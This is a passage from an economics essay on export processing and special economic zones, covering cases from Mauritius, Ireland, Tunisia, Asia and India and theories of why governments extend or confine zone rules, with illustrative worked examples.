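The home economy stayed closed during this boom. Economists measure this with the "effective rate of protection", which compares what a factory can charge for its own part of the work with what it could charge under free trade. Baissac cites an average of more than 100 per cent in 1980. At that rate, a protected factory could charge over twice the free-trade price for turning cloth into a shirt. The average was still 65 per cent at the end of the decade. Protected firms tolerated the zone partly because it hired mostly women, who had not been competing for the same jobs, so it did not push up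 wages elsewhere.

Mauritius was slow to extend the zone's terms to the wider economy. The average tariff on manufactures fell from 86.2 per cent in 1980 to 30.1 per cent in 1994, according to the World Bank. The average tariff on all goods then fell from 19.9 per cent in 2001 to 6.6 per cent in 2007, although the government raised tariffs on a few locally made goods, including clothing and shoes. In 2006 a flat 15 per cent tax on companies and individuals replaced several incentive schemes, according to the OECD. A law passed that year repealed *The Export Service Zones Act 1981*, which had given exporters of services a similar status.

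Baissac credits the zone with encouraging the government to open the rest of the economy, but the timing gives some reason for doubt. The government had called in the International Monetary Fund in 1978 and the World Bank in 1981, during a financial crisis that would have forced some reform anyway. The final steps came when the zone was shrinking. It lost more than 25,000 jobs from 2003, and the international quota system that had sheltered its clothing exports ended in January 2005. Baissac suggests that even this decline may show that the zone had done its job. That is possible, but the claim is hard to test if both growth and decline count as evidence of success.

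### Can a zone make a protected country poorer?

The sugar producers' worry about labour has a counterpart in economic theory. *An economic analysis of the duty-free zone* (Hamada, 1974) found that a zone in a country with a tariff can lower national income, even if the zone attracts investors and pays the going wage.

Suppose a country makes shirts for export and radios for its own market. Either product sells for $100 abroad, but a 50 per cent tariff lets local firms charge $150 for a radio. A worker costs $10 and so does the use of a machine. These numbers are invented, and each price just covers costs:

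| | Shirt | Radio |
|---|---|---|
| Workers needed | 8 | 5 |
| Machines needed | 2 | 10 |
| Cost | $100 | $150 |
| World price | $100 | $100 |

A foreign firm now opens a zone factory, brings its own machines and hires 70 workers at $10 each. If everybody already has a job, this happens:

1. The home economy makes ten fewer shirts, which frees 80 workers and 20 machines.
2. Seventy of the workers go to the zone.
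3. The other ten workers and the 20 machines make two more radios.
4. At world prices, the country has lost $1,000 of shirts and gained $200 of radios. The zone workers earn $700. The country is $100 worse off.

No worker has taken a pay cut. The treasury bears the loss, because the country imports two fewer radios and loses the $50 tariff on each. The zone has drawn labour out of an industry in which the country was competitive and left behind machines that only the protected industry can fully use.

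The result depends on several assumptions. The country is too small to affect world prices, everyone has a job, and workers move freely between industries. The protected industry uses more machines per worker than the export industry. The foreign firm takes its profit home untaxed, and nobody learns anything from the firm. The most important assumption is that the tariff stays. Without it, the extra radios would be worth what they cost to make, and there would be no loss.

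Unemployment changes the answer most. If the 70 workers had been idle, the home economy would have lost no shirts and the country would have gained $700. Saha and Gilbert (2004), in *Immiserizing Growth in a Developing Economy Export Enclave*, show that when workers cannot move easily between jobs, new employment can make up for the lost tariff revenue. Results differ in other models. Tetsu, in *National income, unemployment and a free-trade zone*, reviews one in which a zone in a country with urban unemployment always raises national income, and another in which it may not, because local capital can also move between industries. In Tetsu's own model, a zone in a poor rural area raises rural incomes and lowers city incomes, so national income may rise or fall.

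These models describe different policies. Tetsu points out that Hamada represented a zone as a tariff cut on finished goods, while several later economists, including Tetsu, represented it as a tariff cut on inputs. A tariff cut on inputs is closer to what most EPZs offer.

Hamada's assumptions did not fit Mauritius well in 1971, because so many people were out of work. By 1989 the country had nearly full employment and its domestic industries were still heavily protected, so the danger Hamada described had become more realistic. Grubel, in *Towards a Theory of Free Economic Zones*, treats zones as partial deregulation of activities that a government can effectively separate from the protected ones. Customs officers can keep the goods separate, but the separation is incomplete if zone firms and protected firms hire from the same workforce.

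### What Asia's zones earned and cost

Warr tried to measure the gains with cost-benefit studies of zones in South Korea, Malaysia, Indonesia and the Philippines. These studies count only what the host country's own people gain or lose. If a factory in the zone pays a worker $10 a day and she would otherwise have produced $6 worth of goods, the gain is $4 a day, however much the factory exports. The economist then adds any taxes the factory pays and any profit on the electricity and local materials it buys, and subtracts the cost of roads, buildings and subsidies.

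On this test the Malaysian and Korean zones earned an acceptable return. The Philippine zone at Bataan was very expensive, partly because the government had chosen an isolated site to develop the region, so roads and services cost a lot. The government also gave zone firms cheap, guaranteed loans, which financed more than 90 per cent of their investment. A zone meant to bring in foreign capital was therefore using up scarce local savings. The treasury got little back, because most firms reported losses. Some reported them for over ten years while expanding, probably because they set prices in trade with their parent companies so that the profit appeared abroad.

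Other studies report better results. *Export Processing Zones in Sri Lanka* (Jayanthakumaran and Weiss, 1997) estimates an economic return of 23 per cent for the country's main zones, mostly from textiles and clothing. *Welfare impact of export processing zones on a small island economy* finds a large benefit in Mauritius.

A zone can earn a good return without changing anything outside it. Cost-benefit studies usually assume that the country's other trade policies stay the same, so they leave out the value of any reform the zone might help bring about. *The economics of export processing zones revisited* makes the same criticism of much of the theory. Warr points out that this assumption can also make a zone look better than it is, because the government might have got the same benefits more cheaply by simplifying customs procedures and regulations for everyone.

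### Taiwan and South Korea lost interest

The early zones in Taiwan and South Korea were very successful by the usual measures. Kaohsiung had 164 firms and 57,000 workers in 1972, according to a Japanese-language article by Tetsu. Masan grew from 70 firms and 7,000 workers in 1972 to 115 firms and 21,000 workers a year later.

Warr found that both governments had become much less interested in zones by the early 1990s. Jayanthakumaran's *An Overview of Export Processing Zones* gives one reason. As a country industrialises, workers can earn more outside the zone. If the zone worker in the example could earn $9 elsewhere instead of $6, the gain from employing her in the zone would fall from $4 to $1.

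The zones' main privilege had also spread beyond them. South Korea, Malaysia and the Philippines let exporters outside the zones import materials duty-free and keep them in bonded stores at their own factories. A shirtmaker in Seoul could import cloth duty-free for shirts it sent to America, but it still paid the tariff on cloth for shirts it sold at home. Taiwan and South Korea addressed this by cutting their general tariffs over the following years.

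Warr found that every country that used zones early and became a successful exporter came to rely on them less. Zones stayed important mainly where manufacturers outside them had failed to export. He attributed export success mostly to national policy, especially realistic exchange rates and low inflation, and very little to the zones.

Sometimes the wider economy influenced the zone instead. Governments were embarrassed when they built a zone and few firms came. Warr describes several cases in South and Southeast Asia in which officials then offered tenants privileged access to the home market, with tariffs or quotas to keep out competitors, which made the zone another protected industry.

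### Did Ireland extend Shannon's tax break to the whole country?

Ireland introduced a national tax break before it exempted firms at Shannon from tax on their profits. The country later became famous for low company tax everywhere, but this is a weaker example of a zone rule spreading than it seems.

In December 1956 Ireland halved the tax on profits from increased exports of manufactured goods. The *Finance (Miscellaneous Provisions) Act, 1956* (Irish Statute Book, 1956) sets no geographical limit on the relief within the country. The next government raised the relief to 100 per cent, and by 1960 it covered all manufactured exports. Shannon airport was first with the customs rule, having been a customs-free area since a 1947 law, but its tax exemption dates from 1958, after the national relief had begun.

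Barry (2011), in *Foreign Investment and the Politics of Export Profits Tax Relief 1956*, uses the government's archives to trace the argument over this tax relief. The Department of Industry and Commerce proposed it in 1945. The Department of Finance and the tax authorities resisted it for 11 years, arguing that it was a hidden subsidy and that other groups would demand the same. Then the prime minister, John A. Costello, overruled them in a speech he had reportedly not discussed with other ministers. Ireland's investment agency had sent a mission to the United States, where companies kept asking about tax breaks and mentioned Puerto Rico most often. Ireland may therefore have learned more from Puerto Rico's zone regime than from its own.

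International rules had little effect at this stage. In 1955 Ireland and other members of the OEEC, the forerunner of the OECD, had agreed to end tax breaks for exporters. Officials worried that the new tax relief would break the agreement. Barry found no sign that Ireland asked for permission, and the organisation's reports on the country were largely favourable.

The European Community, which Ireland joined in 1973, had much stronger powers. Its state-aid rules restrict subsidies that favour some firms over others. *Review of Ireland's Corporation Tax Code* (2017), an independent review for the Irish government, sets out what followed:

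- **Late 1970s.** The European Commission considered the export relief unlawful because it favoured exporters. Ireland agreed to close both this relief and Shannon's exemption to new companies and let them expire in 1990.
- **1981.** Ireland introduced a 10 per cent rate for all manufacturers, whether they exported or not. It included the approved businesses at Shannon, even those that did not manufacture anything.
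- **1987.** The Commission allowed Shannon's special treatment to continue because of the airport zone's importance to a poor region.
- **1998.** The Commission changed its mind and decided that the 10 per cent rate was itself state aid.

Ireland then agreed to a single rate of 12.5 per cent on trading profits from 2003. According to the record of the Oireachtas (1998), Ireland's parliament, existing projects at Shannon kept the 10 per cent rate until the end of 2005, and existing manufacturers elsewhere kept it until the end of 2010.

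European pressure only partly explains this change. A privilege for one place was the easiest kind to attack. The Irish Times' *Van Miert targets Ireland's 10% corporation tax* reported that Shannon's terms clearly needed the Commission's approval, but that the European Court of Justice might have to decide about the manufacturing rate. Brussels could demand that Ireland stop favouring some companies, but it did not demand a low rate. Ireland could have complied by taxing Shannon and the manufacturers at the rate other companies paid. The government had already chosen 12.5 per cent in 1997, the year before the settlement, when it could see that the 10 per cent rate would have to go.

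In the mid-1980s, Ireland taxed most company profits at a standard rate of 50% but manufacturers' profits at 10%, according to Walsh and Sanger's *The historical development and international context of the Irish corporate tax system*. After the transition, both groups of companies paid 12.5%. China also ended with a single rate, but the rate for its zone firms rose by two-thirds, compared with only a quarter for Ireland's favoured firms.

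Barry dates the first Irish tariff cuts to 1963, when it became clear that Irish farmers could not get full access to European subsidies unless the country opened its market, so Shannon does not explain the end of tariffs either. Ireland clearly shows special tax terms becoming general, but it is weak evidence that a successful zone persuaded a government to copy it.

### Tunisia changed the tax before it opened the home market

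In April 1972 Tunisia created an "offshore" status for firms that exported almost everything they made. Like the Mauritian EPZ, it applied to factories anywhere in the country. Offshore firms imported materials duty-free and paid no tax on their export profits. "Onshore" firms sold to Tunisians and faced ordinary taxes, tariffs and permits.

The offshore firms created many jobs, mostly in assembling clothes and electrical parts for European companies, but they bought little from onshore suppliers. In 2014 the World Bank concluded in *The Unfinished Revolution* that the division between offshore and onshore firms was holding both back. Onshore firms faced little competition, so they had little reason to improve and were poor suppliers to the exporters. More than half of the economy was closed to new competitors or restricted them.

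Some of the protected firms belonged to the ruling family. World Bank economists also studied 220 companies connected to President Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, whom protesters overthrew in 2011. In 2010 these companies earned about 21 per cent of all private-sector profits but employed only around 1 per cent of private-sector workers. They were concentrated in industries that required official permits or limited foreign investment. Insiders could thus profit from the closed home market while the offshore regime brought in jobs and foreign currency.

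Tunisia began to tax new offshore export profits in 2014, at 10 per cent, and cut the onshore rate from 30 to 25 per cent. The European Union added pressure in December 2017 by briefly putting the country on its list of uncooperative tax jurisdictions. Since 2021 most offshore and onshore companies have paid the same rate, but offshore companies have kept their separate customs status. Tunisia had removed its tariffs on European industrial goods by 2008 under a trade agreement, so by then customs duties probably protected insiders less than permits and barriers to entry did, and the common tax rate did not change those.

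### The Dominican Republic and Kaesong

The Dominican Republic opened its first zone in 1969 and later built dozens. The Asian Development Bank's *Asian Economic Integration Report 2015* lists them among the world's success stories. Zone firms have been exempt from company tax for decades, while other firms pay it. World Trade Organization rules forbid most tax breaks that depend on exporting, and a group of developing countries that included the Dominican Republic and Mauritius had until the end of 2015 to end theirs. A government can comply by dropping the export condition and keeping the tax break, so the rules put less pressure on governments to tax zone firms than they appear to.

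Ending the exemption could also hurt people who never benefited much from it. Jenkins and Kuo (2013) estimate that it would cost the country's lower-paid workers more than nine times what the government would collect from zone firms. Zone factories can move abroad, so they would not accept lower profits for long, and wages would have to fall instead. The workers' loss is presumably so much larger than the revenue because employers outside the zones could also pay similar workers less. The estimate depends on how easily firms can leave, but it shows why a zone's privileges can be hard to withdraw once many people work there.

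The industrial park at Kaesong, which opened in 2004 just north of the border with South Korea, was a far stricter enclave. Around 120 South Korean firms supplied the capital and materials, and about 54,000 North Koreans worked for them. The firms paid wages in dollars to the North Korean authorities, who passed part of the money on to the workers in local currency and goods. Neither government extended Kaesong's rules to the rest of North Korea. The park also depended on relations between the two countries. North Korea withdrew its workers for five months in 2013, and South Korea shut the park in February 2016 after a North Korean nuclear test and rocket launch.

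### India let zone factories sell more at home in 2026

India had 368 officially notified zones in February 2026, according to PIB, the government's press office. Their exports passed 11.7 trillion rupees in the first nine months of the 2025–26 financial year, 32 per cent more than in the same period a year earlier.

Section 30 of India's 2005 zone law treats a sale from a zone to the home market as an import, so customs duty applies to the finished product. This can put a zone factory at a disadvantage even against foreign factories, since India may charge a lower duty on goods from countries with which it has a trade agreement. PwC's *CBIC issues notification extending concessional customs duty benefit* says that better access to the home market was the main request of zone businesses, many of which had idle capacity.

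On 1 April 2026 the government granted part of it, letting zone factories sell some of their output at home at a reduced duty. PIB (2026) gives the limit as 30 per cent of a factory's highest annual exports in the previous three years. A factory that exported goods worth 100 million, 80 million and 60 million rupees in those years could sell 30 million rupees' worth at home at the reduced duty. Because the limit depends on the best year, a factory whose exports have collapsed keeps a large allowance.

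The customs duty relief excludes several sensitive industries, to protect manufacturers outside the zones. It also excludes warehouses and goods that have undergone too little manufacturing. According to the copy of the announcement on TaxGuru, factories that started production after March 2025 don't qualify either. The Tribune's *Customs duty benefits for SEZs to boost manufacturing* reports that about 1,200 factories should benefit.

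The government calls this a one-time measure to help with disruptions to world trade. It lets some goods cross the second line more cheaply in one direction. By the definitions used for China, this is not extension, because factories outside the zones gain no new right to duty-free materials.

### The famous zones are not a sample

| Place | Zone rule | Did it reach the home economy? | Main pressure for change |
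|---|---|---|---|
| Mauritius | Duty-free inputs and tax breaks for exporters, from 1970 | Largely: lower tariffs from the 1980s, one tax rate from 2006 | Financial crisis, then loss of trade preferences |
| Ireland | Customs-free airport from 1947, tax exemption from 1958 | Special tax terms did, with a 12.5% rate from 2003; national export relief was older than Shannon's | Irish ministries, then European state-aid rules |
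| Taiwan and South Korea | Duty-free inputs for exporters, from 1965–70 | Yes, through wider duty relief and lower tariffs | National export policy |
| Tunisia | Offshore status, from 1972 | Tax rates converged by 2021, but customs status stayed separate | Need for revenue, European Union |
| Dominican Republic | Duty-free inputs and tax exemption, from 1969 | No, zone firms kept separate tax terms | World Trade Organization rules |
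| Kaesong | South Korean firms with North Korean workers, from 2004 | No, closed in 2016 | None for extension |
| India | Duty-free zones, under the 2005 law | No, but easier home sales from 2026 | Zone businesses |

The places in the table appear in the literature because something notable happened there. Zones that attracted a few garment factories and changed nothing else are rarely covered at length, so the share of rows where zone rules spread, about half, can't be taken as the rate for all zones. The OECD found export processing zones in 130 countries in a 2007 survey, and the Asian Development Bank describes the results of the early wave as mixed.

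The definition of success adds to the problem. EPAR reports that the World Bank judged the zone programmes of Mauritius, Madagascar and Kenya successful for their jobs, exports and longevity. Judged by longevity, a permanent enclave does better than a zone that becomes unnecessary after ten years because the whole country has adopted its rules.

Copying the famous zones has led to failures. When India planned an electronics zone at Santa Cruz, in Bombay, in the early 1970s, its committee toured the zones in Taiwan and South Korea. Tetsu cites a 1976 study that attributes the Santa Cruz zone's failure to the committee's decision to model it on those zones.

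A fairer test would start with the 29 economies that had zones in 1975, including the forgotten ones, and record what each did with its tariffs and taxes over the next 30 years. It would also need to follow similar countries without zones, because tariffs fell across most of the developing world in the 1980s and 1990s, often under pressure from lenders or as part of trade agreements. A country that had a zone and later opened might well have opened without one.

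## Why would a government extend a zone that works, and why would it refuse?

In the 1990s, economists studying the end of central planning asked in what order governments should introduce reforms, and why people oppose changes that would make most of them better off. They were mostly not writing about zones, but a zone is a partial reform, limited to one place, so their arguments help explain why a government might start with one and why it might then go no further.

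### What a reversible trial is worth

*The Design of Reform Packages under Uncertainty* (Dewatripont and Roland, 1995) models a government that does not know whether a large reform will work and can adopt it all at once or step by step. Going step by step has an option value because the government can drop the rest of the reform if the first part goes badly.

Suppose a national reform has a 40 per cent chance of being worth +10 to the country and a 60 per cent chance of being worth −10. Adopting it at once is worth:

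0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (−10) = −2

A sensible government would refuse. But suppose it can first try the reform in a zone containing 5 per cent of the economy. The trial gains or loses 0.5, with an average loss of 0.1. If the zone succeeds, the government extends the reform and gains 10, and if the zone fails, it stops. The chance to extend is worth 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the total expected gain is 3.9. The whole improvement comes from not having to extend the reform when it fails.

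The government pays for the boundary whether or not the zone succeeds, and it pays to close the zone only if the trial fails:

value of trial = 3.9 − boundary cost − 0.6 × closing cost

| Boundary cost | Closing cost | Value of trial |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.9 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 3 | −0.9 |

In the last row, the trial still beats adopting the reform at once, but doing nothing beats both. A government with a closing cost of 2 or 3 might prefer to leave a failed zone open if that would lose only about 0.5 more. The trial would then lose less than the table shows, but the country would be left with a zone that doesn't work.

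The example assumes that the zone's result holds for the whole country and that the government will extend a successful zone. The trial's value depends heavily on the second assumption. With a boundary cost of 1 and a closing cost of 0.5, the trial is worth 2.6 if extension is certain to follow success and 0.6 if the chance of extension is even. Below a chance of about 35 per cent, its value is negative. These figures exclude anything a successful zone goes on to earn by itself.

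China's record fits this argument in some periods and not in others. The Shanghai free trade zone fits it closely, since its trial had a three-year limit and ended in extension. In the 1980s, however, the government used its option before the trial had produced clear results. Critics were still disputing Shenzhen's success a year after the 14 coastal cities opened. This differs from Mark Lutter's account in Cato Unbound's *Local Governments Are Changing the World*, which says the zones' success was clear within four years and led China to replicate them.

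The Philippine zone at Bataan shows how a trial can become expensive to abandon. *The political economy of special economic zones* (Moberg, 2015) reports that the government upgraded the port, built a dam and put up new offices, but few firms came for a long time. Closing the zone would not have recovered the money spent. Moberg recommends making private investors pay for a zone's infrastructure, so that taxpayers lose little if it stays empty. The Philippines got its first private zones in 1991, and by 2008 it had 76 private zones and seven public ones.

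Investors are also warier of a zone that the government may close. If a factory costs $10 million to build and earns $3 million a year, it will not have recovered its cost after three years, so investors are unlikely to build it in a zone that might close by then. Dewatripont and Roland found that gradual reform may nevertheless increase investment, because firms have less to gain by waiting to see how things turn out. Which effect is larger presumably depends on how likely investors think closure is. Deng Xiaoping called Shenzhen an experiment, which may have reassured sceptical colleagues in Beijing but also gave investors a reason to hesitate.

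### Why people oppose reforms that would help them

A government can believe in a reform and still fail to get it accepted. In *Resistance to Reform*, Fernandez and Rodrik (1991) show that even rational voters who do not mind risk may reject a reform that would benefit most of them. The example below converts their numbers to people and dollars.

A country has 100 workers. Sixty make radios behind a tariff and 40 make shirts for export. Removing the tariff would have these effects:

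- The 40 shirt workers would each gain $20.
- Twenty of the radio workers would move into exporting and also gain $20 each.
- The other 40 radio workers would each lose $20.

The country would be $400 better off. If everyone knew in advance whether they would gain or lose, the reform would pass by 60 votes to 40. But the radio workers don't know which 20 of them will gain. Each has a one-in-three chance of gaining $20 and a two-in-three chance of losing $20, an average loss of $6.67. All 60 therefore vote against the reform, and it fails 60 to 40.

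People can also make the opposite mistake and vote for a reform that turns out to hurt most of them, but then they find out and can repeal it. When they reject a good reform, they learn nothing, so they reject it again the next time. Fernandez and Rodrik call the result a bias towards the status quo because of this asymmetry. The bias does not depend on elections, and could also arise if a government follows the wishes of a typical interest group. Promising to compensate the losers may not help, because the winners will be a majority once the reform is in place and can break the promise.

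The same process can protect a reform once a government has managed to introduce it. *Resistance to Reform* (2004), a comment on the paper of the same title, points out that people move into the activities that benefit from the reform and then vote to keep it, even if they would have opposed it at the start.

A zone might break the deadlock by showing people what the reform does to workers and firms like them. However, good news can also reduce support, as van Wijnbergen and Willems (2016) explain in *Learning Dynamics and Support for Economic Reforms*. Suppose a government plans to privatise 100 firms, and everybody knows that 60 will gain and 40 will lose by the same amount. At first each firm has a 60 per cent chance of gaining, so all of them support the plan. The government starts with 30 of the winners. Only 30 of the remaining 70 firms will gain, so each one's chance has fallen to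 43 per cent. The 70 now oppose the plan, although every firm privatised so far has gained.

Their most striking example is Slovakia, where by 2006 the economy was growing by 6.3 per cent a year and unemployment had fallen from about 20 to 10.6 per cent in four years. Voters still removed the reforming prime minister, Mikuláš Dzurinda, and his successor reversed many of his policies. An election result can have many causes, so the example illustrates the argument but is a weak test of it.

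Van Wijnbergen and Willems think China avoided the problem by reforming region by region instead of industry by industry. Mao had wanted each region to be self-sufficient, so many regions had a similar mix of industries, and a success in one still left likely winners in the others. Soviet regions were more specialised, so reforming one region there would have been much like reforming one industry. The argument also requires that likely winners cannot move into the zone, and van Wijnbergen and Willems credit China's household registration system with preventing this. That condition fits the inland province of Sichuan, another of their examples, better than Shenzhen, where many of the workers and investors had chosen to come from elsewhere.

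South Korea and Taiwan support the original argument about status quo bias, but not the idea that zones overcame it. Fernandez and Rodrik report that authoritarian governments in both places opened up trade in the early 1960s against the wishes of business, which later became the policy's strongest defender. The zones at Kaohsiung and Masan opened only after these national reforms, so business must have learned the benefits of open trade from the reforms themselves.

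The Chinese provincial leaders who asked for zones in 1981 were seeking a privilege whose benefits were easy to foresee, so uncertainty did not hold them back. Fernandez and Rodrik's argument fits China's state workers better, since ending permanent jobs would have helped some of them and hurt others. The government avoided that conflict in 1986 by putting only new workers on contracts.

### Adding a market beside the plan

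Keeping the old terms for existing workers was one example of a wider method. *How Reform Worked in China* (Qian, 2002) sets out Lau, Qian and Roland's (2000) argument that a "dual track" can introduce markets without making anybody worse off. The state keeps the old plan in force for fixed quantities at fixed prices, and lets people trade anything beyond those quantities at market prices.

Suppose the plan requires a steel mill to deliver 100 tonnes to a tractor factory at 500 yuan a tonne. The mill could make another 40 tonnes at a cost of 700 yuan each. A private workshop would pay up to 900 yuan a tonne but has no place in the plan. These prices are invented:

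| | Free all prices at once | Add a market track |
|---|---|---|
| Tractor factory | Pays 800 instead of 500, loses 30,000 yuan | Still pays 500, loses nothing |
| Steel mill | Gains 30,000 on the old steel and 4,000 on the new | Gains 4,000 on the new steel |
| Workshop | Gains 4,000 yuan | Gains 4,000 yuan |

Both methods produce the extra steel and raise total income by 8,000 yuan. But the tractor factory would lose 30,000 yuan if the government freed all prices at once, so it would have reason to oppose that change, while a dual track gives it no reason to object. If the factory has little use for some of its cheap steel, it can resell that steel at the market price, so the steel still goes to whoever values it most.

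The plan stayed roughly fixed for some goods while the market grew. Between 1978 and 1988, the state's purchases of domestic grain rose only from 47.8 to 50.5 million tonnes, while total production rose from 304.8 to 394.1 million. Planned coal deliveries rose by 30 per cent between 1981 and 1989, while market supply more than doubled. Qian contrasts this with Hungary after 1968, where officials were supposed to set prices by supply and demand but in practice bargained with state firms and kept weak ones in business.

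A zone resembles a second track confined to one place. Exporters inside it trade at world prices, while protected firms outside keep their tariff. A zone can still do harm by drawing workers away from useful jobs, as Hamada showed with a model. A dual track also needs officials who can enforce the old obligations. Che and Facchini find in *Dual Track Reforms* that it can cause losses when the government did not fully control both prices and quantities beforehand, because traders exploit price differences over time. Hainan's car dealers exploited price differences between places, but enforcement was weak in a similar way.

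The method works less well at ending the old system than at starting the new one. A fixed steel quota matters less as the economy grows, but a tariff is a percentage, so the protection it provides grows with the home market. In Mauritius, few protected manufacturers opposed the zone, but nobody had an immediate reason to remove the tariff because of it.

Extending a zone usually means taking something away from someone at some point, and failing to compensate those who lose can weaken a reform even when the government is determined to carry it out. *Transition from plan to market* examines a Chinese reform that gave more generating hours to efficient power plants. The reform improved the allocation of electricity within provinces but fell short of its aims, partly because the plants that lost hours received no compensation.

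### Who presses for extension

Officials in regions excluded from a zone see investors going elsewhere and ask for the same terms. Moberg argues that this competition for capital can lead local governments to reform if they have enough power. Qian explains that local governments in China also had a financial reason, because they could keep a large share of any additional tax revenue and so benefited when local businesses did well. Reason's *When Governments Suspend Their Own Rules*, a review of Moberg's later book on zones, reports her view that the Chinese zones gave local officials an incentive to press for further reform, while the Dominican zones did little to encourage it.

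A government can respond to demands for equal treatment without extending the zone. China first responded by giving more places special terms, and in 2008 it equalized company tax by raising the rate in the zones. Officials may also oppose granting a privilege at all because they expect such demands, as those in Ireland's Department of Finance did.

**New exporters.** Some supporters of zones hoped that the zones would create a lobby for reform. Foreign investors would show local firms that exporting was possible, some of those firms would start to export or to supply the zone, and together they would press for lower tariffs. In *Export Processing Zones*, Schrank (2001) compares South Korea with the Dominican Republic to find out when this happens. The two countries had almost the same income per person in 1969, about $520, and set up their first zones at about the same time.

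In the South Korean zones, the share of export value added locally rose from 28 per cent in 1971 to 52 per cent in 1979. In 1997 the Dominican zones imported about $2.4 billion of equipment and materials and bought roughly $13 million worth locally. An American aid programme had tried to find them 40 local suppliers with $80 million in sales, but by 1993 it had found 12, with $4 million in sales. Some of these made cardboard boxes and rubber bands. Many local manufacturers were content with comfortable profits at home and did not want the risk.

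Schrank attributes the difference mainly to the size of the home market. South Korea's was large enough for protected firms to grow, compete and eventually export, while Dominican firms stayed small and depended on the tariff. Mauritius does not fit this theory easily, since it was much smaller than the Dominican Republic and still cut its tariffs. But it did so largely under pressure from lenders, so its tariff cuts are not evidence that exporters there had built the kind of coalition Schrank was looking for.

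In China, exporters seem to have mattered less than provincial leaders and Deng. Shenzhen's early traders even had an interest in keeping the price gap.

Guards, paperwork and queues give a government a reason to remove a zone's boundary, but only a weak reason to extend the zone's rules beyond it. Complaints about traffic helped bring down Shenzhen's fence only after most of the customs and tax differences had gone. In Mauritius and Tunisia, the special status belonged to individual factories, so commuters had no fence to complain about, and the separate rules could last for decades without much public annoyance.

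### Who gains from keeping the difference

A firm with a duty-free licence loses its advantage when every firm gets one, and so does the official who issues the licences. Economists use the term rent-seeking for trying to make money by winning favours from the government instead of by producing something. In *Special economic zones and liberalization avalanches*, Moberg and Tarko (2021) conclude that most zones fail because of rent-seeking, while successful ones benefit other regions economically and politically.

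Moberg (2015) asks why a government would confine good rules to a zone. It might want to bring related firms together, test a policy, or get around opposition to national reform. She finds the first reason unconvincing because officials in the capital rarely know enough about markets to choose the right place and industry. They can reduce this problem by leaving such decisions to investors or local governments. Officials may also have bad motives, and better information would not correct their motives. According to a summary of her later book that Cowen (2017) posted on the blog Marginal Revolution, zones can either encourage rent-seeking or move a country away from it.

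Hainan's traders in 1984 and President Ben Ali's circle in Tunisia both profited from a restricted home market and would have lost money if their country had opened. The traders needed high tariffs and quotas on the mainland for their resale business to be profitable. The Tunisian insiders had little to fear from exporters who operated under separate rules.

A finance ministry can have a more legitimate reason to oppose extension, which is the loss of tax revenue. Suppose firms in a country earn 1,000 million yuan in profits, 50 million of it in a zone that taxes profits at 15 per cent instead of the 33 per cent charged elsewhere. The zone costs the treasury 9 million yuan. Extending its rate to the whole country would cost 180 million, before counting any extra investment it attracted. Extending a rule that lets firms hire on contract costs the treasury almost nothing. This probably helps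 explain why China extended its labour contracts but not its 15 per cent tax rate. Ireland did extend a low rate, but its governments had made low company tax a national strategy and had been giving up much of the revenue for decades.

Leaders may also fear losing control, which is harder to measure. Chen Yun objected to a zone in every province out of this fear. Kaesong is the extreme case, since extending its rules would have put much of North Korea's control over workers and wages at risk. Qian argues that China's reforms lasted when they raised output and also served the interests of people in power. By that standard, a government may refuse to extend an economically successful zone if doing so would threaten those interests.

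### Does a zone relieve the pressure for reform?

The "safety valve" objection is that a zone makes national reform less likely, whereas the earlier objections say only that a zone may not lead to reform. A government with high unemployment and too little foreign currency may eventually have to open its economy. If a zone provides enough jobs and dollars, the government can put this off. Schrank quotes a 1992 World Bank warning that governments would use their zones to "muddle along without reforms".

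A zone can relieve pressure for reform only if it is large compared with the country's problems. Mauritius's zone was large enough to help bring the country close to full employment in the 1980s, while protection for manufacturers remained high. The country later opened further, so if the zone relieved that pressure, it only delayed reform. Schrank suggests that local manufacturers in the Dominican Republic could cite the jobs and foreign currency from the zones as a reason to keep their own protection.

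China's zones were probably too small to have this effect. Qian notes that foreign direct investment was tiny throughout the 1980s and made up only about a tenth of total investment even at its later peak. Four coastal zones could not have solved the employment problems of a country of about a billion people. A small zone also limits the losses if the trial fails, as the worked example showed. The same zone in a small country might employ a large share of the workforce, so it would be a riskier experiment and would give the government a better excuse not to extend it.

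The objection is hard to prove, because nobody can observe the same country without its zones. Recent work on Africa has the same problem. Allen and Ge (2026), in *Fragmenting Commercial Governance*, collected data on more than 500 zones and over 100 laws governing them, and found that countries with weak institutions tend to build more zones. They see zones as a shortcut for governments that cannot yet offer investors reliable courts and rules everywhere. A critic could also conclude from this pattern that governments build zones to avoid improving their courts. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to follow these countries long enough to see whether the courts outside the zones improved.

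## Does success inside a zone show that its rules will work outside?

A trial helps a government decide on a national reform only if the result would hold in the rest of the country. A zone can succeed for reasons that have little to do with its rules, such as a rich neighbour, heavy public spending, or factories that would otherwise have opened in a nearby city. Economists have used Chinese data to test several of these possibilities, starting with how the zones affected the places where they were set up.

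### What zones did for their own areas

A simple comparison of cities with and without zones would be misleading, because the government put its first zones close to Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan, where investors were likely to come anyway. The three main studies therefore use difference-in-differences, which takes the change in a place after it got a zone and subtracts the change over the same years in places without one. If output rose by 50 per cent in zone cities and by 30 per cent in the others, the estimated effect is 20 percentage points. This method removes the effect of a permanent advantage such as a good harbour, which the city had both before and after, but not the effect of an advantage that was already growing.

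Wang (2013), in *The economic impact of Special Economic Zones*, compared municipalities that got a zone in an early round with those that got one later. Both groups eventually had zones, so they should resemble each other more than chosen cities resemble cities the government never picked. Foreign investment rose in the early group without crowding out domestic investment, and wages rose by more than the local cost of living. Later zones brought smaller benefits.

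Alder, Shao and Zilibotti (2013), in *Economic Reforms and Industrial Policy in a Panel of Chinese Cities*, followed 276 cities from 1988 to 2010 and compared each zone city with others in the same province and year. A zone approved by the central government raised a city's output by about 12 per cent on average. When they let the effect build up over time, it reached about 20 per cent after ten years, or about 1.8 per cent of extra growth a year, and then levelled off. When they also counted zones approved by provinces, they found no statistically significant effect. Shenzhen grew by 54 per cent a year between 1980 and 1984, so it is a poor guide to what a typical zone achieved.

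The researchers checked in two ways whether zones had simply gone to more promising cities. First, they looked at inland provinces, where the government had mostly given zones to provincial capitals as an administrative rule, and found the effect there too. Second, they checked whether zone cities were already growing faster than others in the years just before they got their zones, and found no sign of it. Since local officials might have inflated output figures to make a zone look good, the researchers repeated the analysis with electricity use and satellite measurements of each city's brightness at night. Both confirmed the result. Some doubt remains, because a provincial capital may benefit from other policies introduced at about the same time as its zone.

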